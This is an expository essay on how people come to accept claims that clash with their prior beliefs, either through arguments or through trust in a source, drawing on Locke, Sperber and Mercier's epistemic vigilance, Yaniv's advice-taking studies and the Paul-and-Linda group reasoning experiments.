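# Accepting Claims That Conflict with Prior Beliefs, by Argument or by Trust in the Source

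## What happens when a claim clashes with existing beliefs

People learn most of what they know from other people. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything one person tells another as true, including a friend's remark about the trains as well as a witness's statement in court. People accept most testimony easily because it fits what they already think or concerns something they have no view on. They usually reject testimony that contradicts their beliefs, but an argument they feel able to judge, or a source they trust more than their own opinion, can lead them to accept it.

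John Locke gives an early example in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690). A Dutch ambassador was telling the king of Siam about Holland, and said that in cold weather the water there grew so hard that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the strange things he had heard so far because he took the ambassador for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

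The king was wrong about ice, but it is hard to call him foolish. An Englishman who hears that somebody crossed frozen water in a sharp winter will believe it readily, as Locke points out, since it agrees with what usually happens there. The king heard much the same report from a man he respected. What differed was his prior, meaning how probable a person takes a claim to be before hearing the new testimony or argument. Where a hearer's experience has always run the other way, Locke thought, even a witness of spotless credit will hardly win belief. (David Hume later applied a similar weighing to reports of miracles.)

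The plausibility check is the comparison of a new claim with the beliefs it brings to mind. A clash counts against the claim. The ambassador's story clashed with what the king knew of water, so the king doubted the ambassador as well as the story.

People reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or provides good arguments, according to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). Locke illustrates these two routes to accepting a claim. One man works through the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and sees that each step holds. He takes the argument route, because he accepts the claim after judging that the reasons support it. Another man has never looked at the proof, but accepts the result because a mathematician of good reputation affirms it. He takes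 the trust route, because he relies on the source without judging the reasons. If he had previously thought otherwise and dropped his own view on the mathematician's word, that would be deference, which means adopting a source's view in place of one's own because one trusts the source.

### How the check works

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental processes by which people assess communicated information and its sources. They first contrast communication with perception. Someone who believes that Joan is in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room updates that belief at once. If another person tells them that Joan is in the living room, three things can happen.

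A hearer who does not regard the source as reliable can simply reject the claim, as most people would if a drunk in the street announced a white elephant round the corner. If the source seems authoritative and the hearer holds the contrary belief only weakly, the hearer gives up the belief. For example, someone who takes Gil for a man in his early twenties will change their mind when Gil says he is 29. The hard case is when the hearer is confident of both the source and the belief. Suppose Lucy, rather than Gil himself, says that Gil must be in his early thirties. The hearer must either revise the estimate of Gil's age or trust Lucy less, and the conflict alone does not determine which. The king of Siam faced the same choice and stopped trusting the ambassador.

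A claim can clash with existing beliefs without directly contradicting any of them. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, and the hearer believes that Gil is a doctor, the two conflict only because the hearer also believes, much more firmly, that medical training takes many years. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that restores coherence. When two revisions seem about equally good, the hearer usually has to choose between them consciously. Their account is based on analysis and invented examples, so it describes the options but doesn't measure how often people choose each one.

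Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they believe. *Epistemic Vigilance* proposes that people check it against the beliefs they already use to understand it. To understand an utterance, a hearer has to recall some background beliefs that would make it relevant and draw inferences from the utterance and those beliefs together. Those inferences sometimes reveal a contradiction, and because the hearer draws them anyway, this check takes almost no extra effort.

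The check covers only the few beliefs that are active at the time. The king's beliefs about water all came from a warm country, and presumably "water is liquid" was the one that came to mind. He had probably also watched molten wax or metal harden as it cooled. If the ambassador had reminded him of that, the king would have had some reason to believe the story. Sperber and colleagues point out that a hearer may hold other, less active beliefs that would have supported the claim, and that a speaker can bring them to mind. A hearer can also accept a false claim because the belief that contradicts it stayed inactive.

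### How much people discount advice

The king rejected the ambassador's claim outright. When a claim is a numerical estimate, a hearer can move part of the way toward it, so psychologists can measure how much testimony changes people's beliefs. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight that people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they gave both less weight than their own opinions.

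A later paper has the fuller design and numbers. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, beside their own first answer and an estimate by another student, which a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50. They gave a final answer and earned a small bonus for each one that was more accurate than average. If $i$ is the initial estimate, $a$ the advice and $f$ the final estimate, the weight of advice is

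$$w = \frac{|f - i|}{|a - i|}$$

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 that the participant adopted it entirely. In the sample question a participant dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A weight of 0.5 would put the final answer between 1867 and 1868. The average weight in the experiment was 0.27, which would put it at about 1885. (The canal opened in 1869.)

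Of the 30 participants, 28 gave the advice an average weight below one half, although the advisers were slightly more accurate overall than the participants. Yaniv later used the true dates to calculate the best weight, which averaged 0.44. Across the many similar experiments since then, the average weight is nearer 0.4, and it approaches one half when participants believe the adviser is good.

Two further experiments, Study 2 (48 participants) and Study 3 (76 participants), varied how far the advice lay from the participant's own answer. In Study 2, the advice came from other people's real estimates, at average distances of about 24, 50 and 94 years. In Study 3, the computer made up the advice by adding a fixed number of years to the participant's answer or subtracting it. Yaniv split the participants in each study in half by the accuracy of their first answers.

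| Average weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, more knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Study 2, less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Study 3, more knowledgeable half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Study 3, less knowledgeable half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

People who knew more gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own view. People who knew less did so in only one of the two experiments. Distant advice still moved these participants more in absolute terms. A weight of 0.17 on advice 94 years away is a shift of about 16 years, while a weight of 0.33 on advice 24 years away is a shift of about 8. Few students care much about when the Suez Canal opened, so the experiments provide little evidence about beliefs that matter deeply to people.

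### When discounting is reasonable

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own answer but have no access to the adviser's, so their own view seems better supported. This fits the finding that knowledgeable participants discounted more, since they had more reasons to recall. He doubts the more obvious explanation, which is vanity.

People also have good reasons to be cautious about advice that don't apply in a laboratory. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* concedes that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but adds that outside the laboratory too much trust can turn out very badly. A contributor to the online discussion *Decision-making for a social world* argues from evolution that a person's own mind works for that person's good, while other people may gain by misleading them. Discounting advice could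 therefore be a sensible habit in ordinary life but look like an error in an experiment where the advisers are honest.

A gap of 94 years between a participant's estimate and the advice shows that one of them is badly wrong, but not which. The sensible response depends on who is more prone to large errors, and participants responded fairly sensibly. In Study 2, the more knowledgeable half started with an average error of 35 years, so a wildly different answer was probably the adviser's mistake. The less knowledgeable half started with an average error of 64 years. They gave far advice about half the weight and cut their error by 27%, against 6% for the others. In Study 3, half the advice pointed away from the truth by design. Advice hardly improved anyone's accuracy, so caution lost them little accuracy. Even there, participants gave more weight to advice that happened to point the right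 way (0.33 against 0.23 for the more knowledgeable half at the intermediate distance). Yaniv presumes that they could remember more in its favour. If so, checking whether advice was plausible helped them somewhat, even without arguments or reputations to go on.

People lose surprisingly little accuracy by discounting advice from a single adviser. In the first experiment, most of the benefit came from people adjusting their estimates at all. Advice reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, even though people gave it little weight. If everyone had added 0.17 to that weight on every question, the error would have fallen by only another 3 to 6%, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

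Discounting other people's opinions reduces accuracy more when several people disagree with the hearer. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Eight independent advisers, each as accurate as the hearer, should together get eight ninths of the weight. Discounting also reduces accuracy more when the adviser is an expert. *Context of advice*, another chapter of the same thesis, notes that even an equal split is a form of discounting when the adviser is more accurate than the hearer.

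### Whether people believe first and check afterwards

In the account so far, a hearer understands a claim, compares it with existing beliefs and then accepts or rejects it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed instead that people accept whatever they understand and reject it, if at all, in a separate step that takes effort. Porot and Mandelbaum defend this view, which philosophers call Spinozan, in *Belief*. On the rival Cartesian view, a person can understand a claim without yet believing it, and believing takes as much effort as rejecting.

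In Gilbert's best-known experiment, participants read sentences containing invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", which were supposedly about the Hopi language. After each sentence, a signal indicated whether it was true or false, and on some trials the experimenters distracted participants while the signal appeared. Participants later tended to remember false sentences from those trials as true, but remembered true sentences as false far less often. If people began in a neutral state, distraction should produce both errors about equally. In a 1993 study by Gilbert and colleagues, participants under mental load read a fictional police report that contained details marked as false. They still recommended longer prison terms when the false details were incriminating and shorter ones when they were exculpatory. Porot and Mandelbaum take this to show that the participants had come to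 believe the details, since they reasoned from them.

Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to make an effort. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the sentences were ones whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues think that understanding a claim requires a tentative stance of trust, in which the hearer works out what would follow if the claim were true. This falls short of believing it, and the hearer checks the claim at the same time. They also ask how people who check only when circumstances call for it could notice those circumstances without already being on watch.

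The irrelevance reply fits the Hopi sentences better than the police reports, where the false details were plainly relevant to the prison sentence. But neither experiment tests a case like the king of Siam's, in which a claim conflicted with existing beliefs. Participants had no beliefs about Hopi vocabulary or a fictional crime, so a plausibility check had nothing to compare the claims with. The distraction removed the label marking a statement as true or false. People then treated the unlabelled statement as true, which is compatible with an early check that found no clash.

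Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have encountered it before. Porot and Mandelbaum cite experiments in which this held even for statements that participants knew to be false, including "The Earth is a perfect square". They think the simplest explanation is that mere exposure causes belief. This is the strongest evidence for their view, but a person can give a claim a higher rating and still reject it, for example by going from certain that the Earth is not a square to very nearly certain. Repetition does seem to show that checking a claim against known facts does not cancel every effect of having heard it.

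Despite their dispute, Porot and Mandelbaum agree with Sperber and colleagues that people have a mechanism that screens claims for plausibility and for the reliability of the source. They think it requires attention and that people mostly use it when they expect to hear something that threatens their views. They also think people's response depends on which belief is threatened. Most people will give up the belief that the Amazon is the longest river as soon as they see evidence for the Nile, but they defend beliefs central to their sense of who they are, sometimes against good evidence. This complicates Sperber and colleagues' three cases, in which the outcome depends only on how confident the hearer is in the belief and in the source.

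### Whether people are gullible

Mercier has built the idea of vigilance into a general case that people are not gullible. He gave the evolutionary argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides on average. If listening had mostly done harm, listeners would have evolved to stop, much as cave animals lose their sight. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans take in vastly more information from others, and Mercier argues that they can do so safely because they check it. He calls the checking mechanisms open vigilance because their main function is to let more information in.

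The argument shows that listening must have been beneficial on average, but not how good the checks are. Porot and Mandelbaum offer another evolutionary account, in which most of what people say is true, so a mind that accepts first and rejects only occasionally would save effort and seldom go wrong. Evidence about actual behaviour therefore matters more. Children resist false statements early. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which 16-month-old infants noticed when someone used a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds tried to correct assertions they believed to be false. Mercier argues that, among adults, propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups.

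False beliefs still spread, but Mercier argues that people hold most of the popular ones "reflectively", meaning that the beliefs have little effect on the rest of their thinking or on what they do. In an interview, he gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who announces that an all-powerful CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 but shows no fear of the CIA. By contrast, an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents tends to keep quiet out of fear.

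The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that checks that evolved among acquaintances may fail in a world full of strangers and professional persuaders. Mercier granted that people sometimes accept bad information, but thinks they more often reject information they should have accepted. He says people who refuse vaccines or believe an election was stolen have all heard the correct version somewhere. That is true, and like the king of Siam, they rejected it. But most of them also heard the false version from someone and believed it, so they were not entirely free of credulity.

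## How an argument can make an implausible claim acceptable

People sometimes reject a claim that their own beliefs support, because they have never put those beliefs together. If the ambassador had reminded the king of Siam that molten wax hardens as it cools and asked why water should be different, the king would have had to think of a reason or admit that ice was possible, even though the ambassador had told him nothing new.

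Arguments work in much the same way. Suppose a hearer believes $p$ and $q$ but rejects $r$. The hearer may see no problem until somebody points out that $r$ follows from $p$ and $q$. The hearer then cannot coherently believe both and still reject $r$. If the hearer is much surer of $p$ and $q$ than of $r$ being false, accepting $r$ is the smallest revision that restores coherence. The plausibility check counted against $r$ when the hearer compared it with whatever came to mind first. When the hearer also considers $p$ and $q$, they see that rejecting $r$ conflicts with those beliefs.

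A hearer who is certain that $r$ is false can instead validly conclude that $p$ or $q$ is false. An argument for an implausible claim therefore needs premises that the hearer finds hard to give up. These can be old beliefs or new information that the hearer is willing to accept.

In a passage that Sperber and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Paul Grice noticed how much arguing for a claim differs from ordinary telling. If Ann tells Ben that she has a seashell in her pocket, he believes it because she said so, but if she shows him the shell, he believes it because he has seen it. Grice thought that a speaker who tells somebody something intends the hearer to believe it partly because the hearer recognises that intention. He saw that a proof does not fit this description, because a speaker who argues from $p$ and $q$ to $r$ wants the hearer to believe $r$, but not on her word. "The premises,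 not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", Grice wrote, where U is the speaker.

If Grice is right, a proof from a rival or a known liar should be as persuasive as one from a friend, as long as the hearer already accepts the premises and can check the steps. The hearer then relies on the argument alone. Many everyday arguments also depend on trust, because the hearer accepts a premise on the speaker's word and checks only what follows from it.

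### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that people reason mainly to argue with one another. Their argumentative theory of reasoning starts from a problem that vigilance creates. A listener who is careful about whom to trust will reject some true and useful information, and an honest speaker will often fail to get it across. Reasons let the speaker persuade a listener who doesn't trust her, and let the listener accept surprising information at less risk. Some of the background comes from *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), where Sperber argued that a good share of what people learn from others is likely to be false even when communication works as it should.

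The theory predicts that people are worse at producing reasons than at judging other people's. A speaker who wants to win looks only for reasons that support their side, and has little need to improve them, since the listener will object if they are too weak. A listener who might be misled has to be stricter. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber say that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. Mercier infers that the more a group disagrees, the more its members evaluate arguments instead of producing them, and the better they reason.

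Experiments can test how well people judge arguments, but they provide weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. People might judge simple arguments well even if their ancestors mostly used reasoning to make plans by themselves.

### A problem with a short proof

Much of the evidence comes from demonstrative problems. A demonstrative problem is one whose correct answer people can show to follow from information that everyone involved accepts. Psychologists choose ones that most people get wrong, because the correct answer then behaves like an implausible claim. One example has become a favourite:

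Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married, and Patrick is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people say that the answer cannot be determined. Linda is part of both pairs, and the problem does not say whether she is married, so her status seems to be the missing fact. But she must be either married or unmarried.

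- If Linda is married, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried.
- If Linda is unmarried, Paul is a married person looking at her.

The answer is yes in both cases. It is probably hard to see because each case involves a different pair of people, so we can tell that a married person is looking at an unmarried person without being able to tell who the married person is.

A person who said "cannot be determined" already accepted everything the proof needs, including the premise that Linda is either married or not. They had not considered the two possibilities one at a time. In one experiment, some participants followed the logic but still refused to answer yes, because widowers and people in civil unions may not fit either category. These participants had found the one premise that a careful person could reject, though the researchers understandably left them out of the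 analysis.

### Whether people follow the argument or the confidence

Groups solve such problems far better than individuals. On the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, 10 to 20% of people succeed alone, but 70 to 80% have succeeded after discussing it in small groups. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports that most people, including specialists, do not expect this improvement.

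The gain may come from confidence rather than argument, since those who have found the right answer may also be surer of themselves, and the others may just follow whoever sounds most certain. Zarnoth and Sniezek found evidence of this in a 1997 experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

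Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, set out to separate the effect of arguments from that of the speaker's confidence. They first had 42 students in Paris solve three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, though most people say 10. After each answer, the student read a printed justification from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice or phrase such as "it's obvious" to convey certainty. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched in 18 of 40 cases. None of the 35 cases in which a student was right and read an argument for the wrong answer led to a switch.

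The researchers then gave the Paul and Linda problem to 215 people online and asked how confident they were. The analysis covered 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. Their confidence averaged 75% of the scale, and their most common rating was the highest available, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about". After reading one argument for the right answer, 65 of them (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of those could then explain correctly why the answer was yes. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem from the start gave up the right answer.

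Confident people were no harder to persuade. Among participants with the wrong answer, 42% of the more confident half switched, against 36% of the less confident half, a difference well within chance. Those who rated their reason for the wrong answer more highly switched more often (46% against 30%). A smaller follow-up found a gap in the same direction, but it could have been chance, so it is safer to conclude that confidence did not stop people from giving up the wrong answer than that it made them easier to persuade.

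People might still have been reacting to how neat and logical the argument sounds. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at someone who was *also* married. The answer then depends on whether Linda is married, so "cannot be determined" is correct. The same argument for "yes" persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly. With the original question, 21 of 50 people had switched when they saw the same pair of arguments, one for each answer. The wording of the arguments was identical, so people must have checked whether it supported the conclusion. Five other arguments for the original answer, drawn at random from those participants had written, persuaded 49% of people on average, so the researchers had not picked an unusually persuasive one.

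In face-to-face discussion, people can express their confidence freely. Trouche and colleagues had Swiss students solve the Paul and Linda problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Of the 22 groups analyzed, 11 began with at least one member who had the right answer, and all 11 ended with it. In five of them, one person persuaded companions who had all agreed on a wrong answer, and in four, the person with the right answer was not the most confident. Three other groups worked out the answer although no member had it at the start. More than half of the students who had the right answer after the discussion then solved two new problems alone. The answer to one of these was "cannot be determined", so merely learning to say yes would not have been enough to solve both.

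French ten-year-olds behaved similarly on two arithmetic problems but not on a third. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He spends €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. Many children said €10, because he seems to gain €10, lose €10 when he buys the stamp back for more than he sold it for, and then gain €10 again. Only eight of the thirteen groups that had a member with the right answer adopted it, and groups often adopted a confident member's wrong answer.

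Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were right could do the sum but could not explain what was wrong with the other calculation. Adults have trouble with the problem too. In an earlier study, 46% of undergraduates gave the tempting answer when one object was sold twice, compared with 12% when the problem described two different objects. The stamp problem shows that a correct argument can fail because the hearer may follow every step and still have what looks like an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. To remove the clash, the speaker has to explain the mistake as well as prove the answer.

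### How far an argument can spread

An argument that persuades one person may not spread much further, because each person may repeat it less accurately than the last, as happens with rumours. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested this in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, using the Paul and Linda problem and, in their first study, the bat-and-ball problem.

That study involved 226 first-year students at the University of Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked alone, writing down an answer five times over about four minutes. In six groups, students could then talk to up to eight neighbours and tried to reach a consensus across the room. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak. Correct answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 students in one group and 3 of 24 in another had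 the correct answer beforehand. Students who could only see each other's answers did not improve on the Paul and Linda problem. On the bat and ball problem they improved slowly, but no faster than they had alone.

In the groups that talked, students with wrong answers most often rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. One group started its discussion with no member who had the right answer, and none had it at the end. Small groups sometimes discover an answer that none of their members had, as the three Swiss groups did, but discussion is much better at spreading good arguments than at producing them.

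The second study removed discussion. Thirty people online solved the Paul and Linda problem and explained their answers. The researchers chose four complete and correct explanations and showed each to a new set of people, who had already answered the problem themselves. These people could change their answer, and then they wrote their own explanation. The researchers drew one explanation at random from each set to show to the next, and continued for eight generations, with 423 participants in all. The arguments persuaded people about as often at the end as at the beginning.

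This chain was less like a rumour than it sounds, because the researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments by people who had first given the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that people who have understood an argument can write one that works as well as the one they read, but not that arguments survive when anybody can pass on anything.

People seemed to rebuild the argument from their new understanding instead of copying it. Some wrote longer and clearer explanations than they had received. In a follow-up with 295 people, half read a complete argument and half an incomplete one, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". Among people who first gave the usual wrong answer, the complete arguments persuaded 49.6% and the incomplete ones 22.2%. But of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one. Perhaps they were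 already close to seeing the answer and needed only a hint.

Claidière and colleagues next tested whether a majority or an authority could also persuade people. They told some participants that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered yes, and others that only 5 had. Speaking as the experimenters, they told a different set of participants that yes was the correct answer. In each experiment, some people also received an argument.

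| What people with the usual wrong answer received | Share who switched to "yes" |
|---|---|
| An incomplete argument from an earlier participant | 22% |
| A complete argument from an earlier participant | 50% |
| News that 45 of 50 people had said yes | 0% |
| News that 5 of 50 people had said yes | 0% |
| News that 45 of 50 had said yes, with one argument for each side | 62% |
| News that 5 of 50 had said yes, with one argument for each side | 47% |
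| The experimenters' word | 39% |
| The experimenters' word and an argument | 78% |

The zeros are striking, but the majority were strangers answering a puzzle that looks easy and might well be a trick, so people who were certain of their own answer had little reason to think the strangers knew better. When arguments came with the numbers, the gap between 62% and 47% was too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance, so the study can't rule out that a majority helped a little.

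Far more people accepted the answer when the experimenters told them it was right, presumably because the experimenters had set the problem and knew the answer. But the effect did not spread beyond the people who were told. Only 7 of the 22 who accepted the answer on authority alone could give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also seen an argument. None of them mentioned the experimenters when explaining their answer. The researchers then showed new participants the sentence "The experimenters told us that was the right answer", as if another participant had written it. This is an argument from expertise, whose premise is that a competent source holds the claim. It persuaded four of the 28 people who had started with the usual wrong answer, and only one of those four repeated the argument.

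Claidière and colleagues conclude that argumentation seems to be necessary and sufficient for the spread of some counterintuitive beliefs. But an argument was neither necessary nor sufficient for one person to accept the answer, since the experimenters persuaded 39% without one, and half of those who read a complete argument kept the wrong answer.

The researchers' own model of a population makes this limit clearer. In each generation, a tenth of people find the correct argument alone. Everyone else hears $n$ arguments from the previous generation, and if at least one is correct, they accept it and can repeat it with probability $t$. The share of people $p$ who have the correct argument then settles where

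$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,t\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]$$

If people hear one argument each, $t$ has to be about 0.9 for half the population to end up with the correct answer. If they hear three or more, a $t$ of roughly 0.5 is enough. In the follow-up study, $t$ for a complete written argument was about 0.33. At that value, the equation gives 14% of people ending up with the correct answer after hearing one argument, and less than 40% however many they hear. Discussion did much better in the Lyon classrooms, presumably because a doubtful listener could ask questions and get a different explanation, which the model leaves out.

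### What has to be in place

All these successes depended on premises that everyone shared. The participants knew what marriage is and could add up prices, and they took the rest from the problem. Discussion can make answers worse when people lack a necessary concept. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993) in which groups of schoolchildren did worse after discussing a problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed. The children had presumably never learned that distinction, and the wrong answer may have been more sensible given what they knew.

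The steps also have to be short enough for the hearer to check. The proof about Linda has two cases and fits in a sentence, yet leaving out an easily supplied part of it cut its success by more than half. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis, who defined this kind of problem in 1986, wrote that those who are wrong must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and that the person who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

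Conditions like these can be used to explain away failures. If researchers decide that a problem was not demonstrative whenever people fail to accept the right answer, then people will accept the right answer on every demonstrative problem by definition. It is fair to exclude the angular-speed problem, since anyone could have predicted that the children lacked the concept. But the stamp problem should count as a real failure, because it needs only addition and subtraction and the researchers selected it themselves.

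The participants also had no strong reason to suspect the person arguing with them of a trick. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says that discussion improves reasoning when group members disagree about something but have common incentives. This was true of the students in Lyon and Neuchâtel, since nobody gained by misleading a classmate about Linda. Suspicion may matter little when the hearer can check every step. Claidière and colleagues cite later experiments in which people accepted a strong enough argument even when they doubted the source's competence or goodwill. Suspicion matters more as an argument grows longer, because clever people can build sound-looking arguments for false claims, and a hearer who cannot find the error may be right to think that there is one.

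### Vaccines and evolution

Vaccination sounds implausible to someone hearing of it for the first time, because it involves protecting a healthy child from a disease by injecting something made from the germ that causes it. The argument for it is that the body learns to recognise a germ and fights it faster the next time, and a vaccine lets it learn from a weakened or partial germ without the full illness. Someone who accepts these premises can see why vaccination should work.

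But the hearer cannot check these premises against their own memory, as they can with marriage. They may know that people seldom catch measles twice, which supports the first premise, but their experience doesn't tell them whether a particular vaccine contains enough of the germ to make the body immune and too little to harm it. That knowledge comes from trials on thousands of people, and the hearer has to take somebody's word for the results. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, by Mercier, Majima and colleagues, accordingly lists the efficacy of vaccines and the harmlessness of genetically modified crops among the beliefs that people acquire by deference.

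Evolution is similar, though readers can check more of the argument themselves. Anyone can see that puppies in a litter differ, that they resemble their parents, and that breeders change a breed by choosing which dogs mate. It is then easy to see that nature could do the same when some animals survive and others don't. Many people who reject evolution accept this much but find it implausible that human beings and oak trees share an ancestor. The argument for that depends on the ages of rocks, the order of fossils and comparisons of DNA, which few people have checked for themselves.

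An argument can still help in such cases, because it changes what the hearer has to take on trust. The claim that an injection of germ material protects children may conflict with a parent's beliefs. The report that fewer vaccinated children fell ill in an outbreak conflicts with far fewer of those beliefs, so a parent with ordinary trust in doctors may accept it easily and then conclude that the injection protects children. The same argument does almost nothing to persuade a parent who thinks that drug companies falsify their trials, because that parent can agree that the conclusion follows from the report but reject the report itself.

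### Why success with puzzles may not carry over

The participants in these experiments were confident in their belief about Linda but had little commitment to it. They had formed it a few minutes earlier, nobody else knew or cared about it, and they lost nothing by giving it up. Claidière and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with examples from science, where people do have a great deal at stake. Mathematicians quickly accepted Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided, although it defeated a programme on which David Hilbert had staked much of his reputation. However, Gödel's readers shared his premises and had the training to check his steps, which often isn't true in public controversies. A few famous successes are also weak evidence of how often good arguments fail.

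The premises of most arguments outside mathematics make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. A reluctant hearer can therefore object that the sample was small, or that something else explains the result, and some of these objections will be reasonable. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people's existing views affected how they judged evidence. Trouche and colleagues suspect that their own participants avoided this bias because the argument was so short that they saw the point before they began to think of replies. If they are right, the result depends on the argument being short enough to grasp at once, which arguments about vaccines or evolution are not.

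Even good arguments fail to persuade people on some puzzles. Stanovich and West (1999) had people read arguments for and against the textbook answers to several reasoning problems. On most of the problems, more people moved towards the textbook answer than away from it. This did not happen on problems about base rates, which ask people to combine a piece of evidence with how common something is in general. Specialists had long disputed the correct answers to some of these problems, so it is not surprising that the arguments didn't settle them for everyone else. People also misjudge which arguments they can assess, and when a problem looks simple, they have no reason to suspect that they can't assess the arguments about it.

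Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that some true claims may be more deeply counterintuitive than the answer to a puzzle. Geometries in which parallel lines meet may conflict with people's basic sense of space, while 5 cents is at worst a surprising price for a ball. Even with the ball, the wrong answer still has some appeal after a person has understood the right one. Claidière and colleagues think people probably have to reconstruct the argument each time they want to convince themselves or somebody else. That takes a few seconds for the Linda puzzle. When an argument takes a term of lectures to set out, most people will later remember only that it once convinced them, and will trust their past judgement much as they might trust another person's.

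## How trust in a source can make an implausible claim acceptable

The king of Siam could have believed in ice without hearing any argument if he had trusted the ambassador more than his own experience of water. He would have needed to think that the ambassador knew what Dutch winters were like and was telling him the truth about them. Sperber and colleagues call these two conditions competence and benevolence. A competent source has true information about the topic. A benevolent source intends to share that information with this particular hearer, instead of misleading them or not caring whether they learn the truth.

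The king had little reason to doubt the ambassador's competence, since an adult can hardly be mistaken about whether people walk on water in his own country. That may be why the king accused him of lying. If the ambassador had known the country only from books, the king could still have believed he was honest and concluded that someone had fooled him.

A source can be trustworthy on one occasion and not on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows as much about prints as before, but now has a reason to mislead. Judging a source afresh for every statement takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov (2006), people rated how trustworthy strangers looked after seeing their faces for a tenth of a second. Their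 ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings that people gave with no time limit. A longer look therefore changes people's impressions rather little, but this doesn't show that the impressions are accurate. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when they have had training and the liars are three years old.

Sperber and colleagues still think that general impressions can have some basis. People who deal with the same neighbours for years may find that honesty benefits them in the long run, and some will adopt it as a policy. Their past conduct is then a better guide to their honesty than their faces. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before and who, from what the children have seen or heard, are kind. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

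Levy (2017) argues in *Due deference to denialism* that many people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or evolution seem no less informed or rational than most who accept it. He thinks much of the difference lies in whom they defer to, which depends on the signs of competence and benevolence they use to decide whose testimony to accept.

### Track record, confidence and majorities

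A hearer has to infer a source's competence, and the most direct evidence is a track record, meaning what the hearer knows of how often the source has been right. The hearer can build one only by later finding out whether the source's claims were true. The king had believed the ambassador's earlier stories about Holland without being able to check any of them, so he had no track record to weigh against the implausibility of the story about ice.

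A source's confidence helps a hearer judge an implausible claim if the source is surer when right than when wrong. If the source is always certain, that certainty doesn't help the hearer tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among many people also supports a claim, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but it is much weaker evidence if they all got their answer from one person.

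In *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017) measured how people learn to trust a source with a good track record. They showed 100 participants a cloud of 50 moving dots, some drifting in a common direction and the rest moving at random. Participants estimated the common direction, saw a partner's estimate, and could then revise their own before the correct answer appeared. Each participant kept the same partner for 15 rounds. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task, without telling participants, by changing how many dots moved together.

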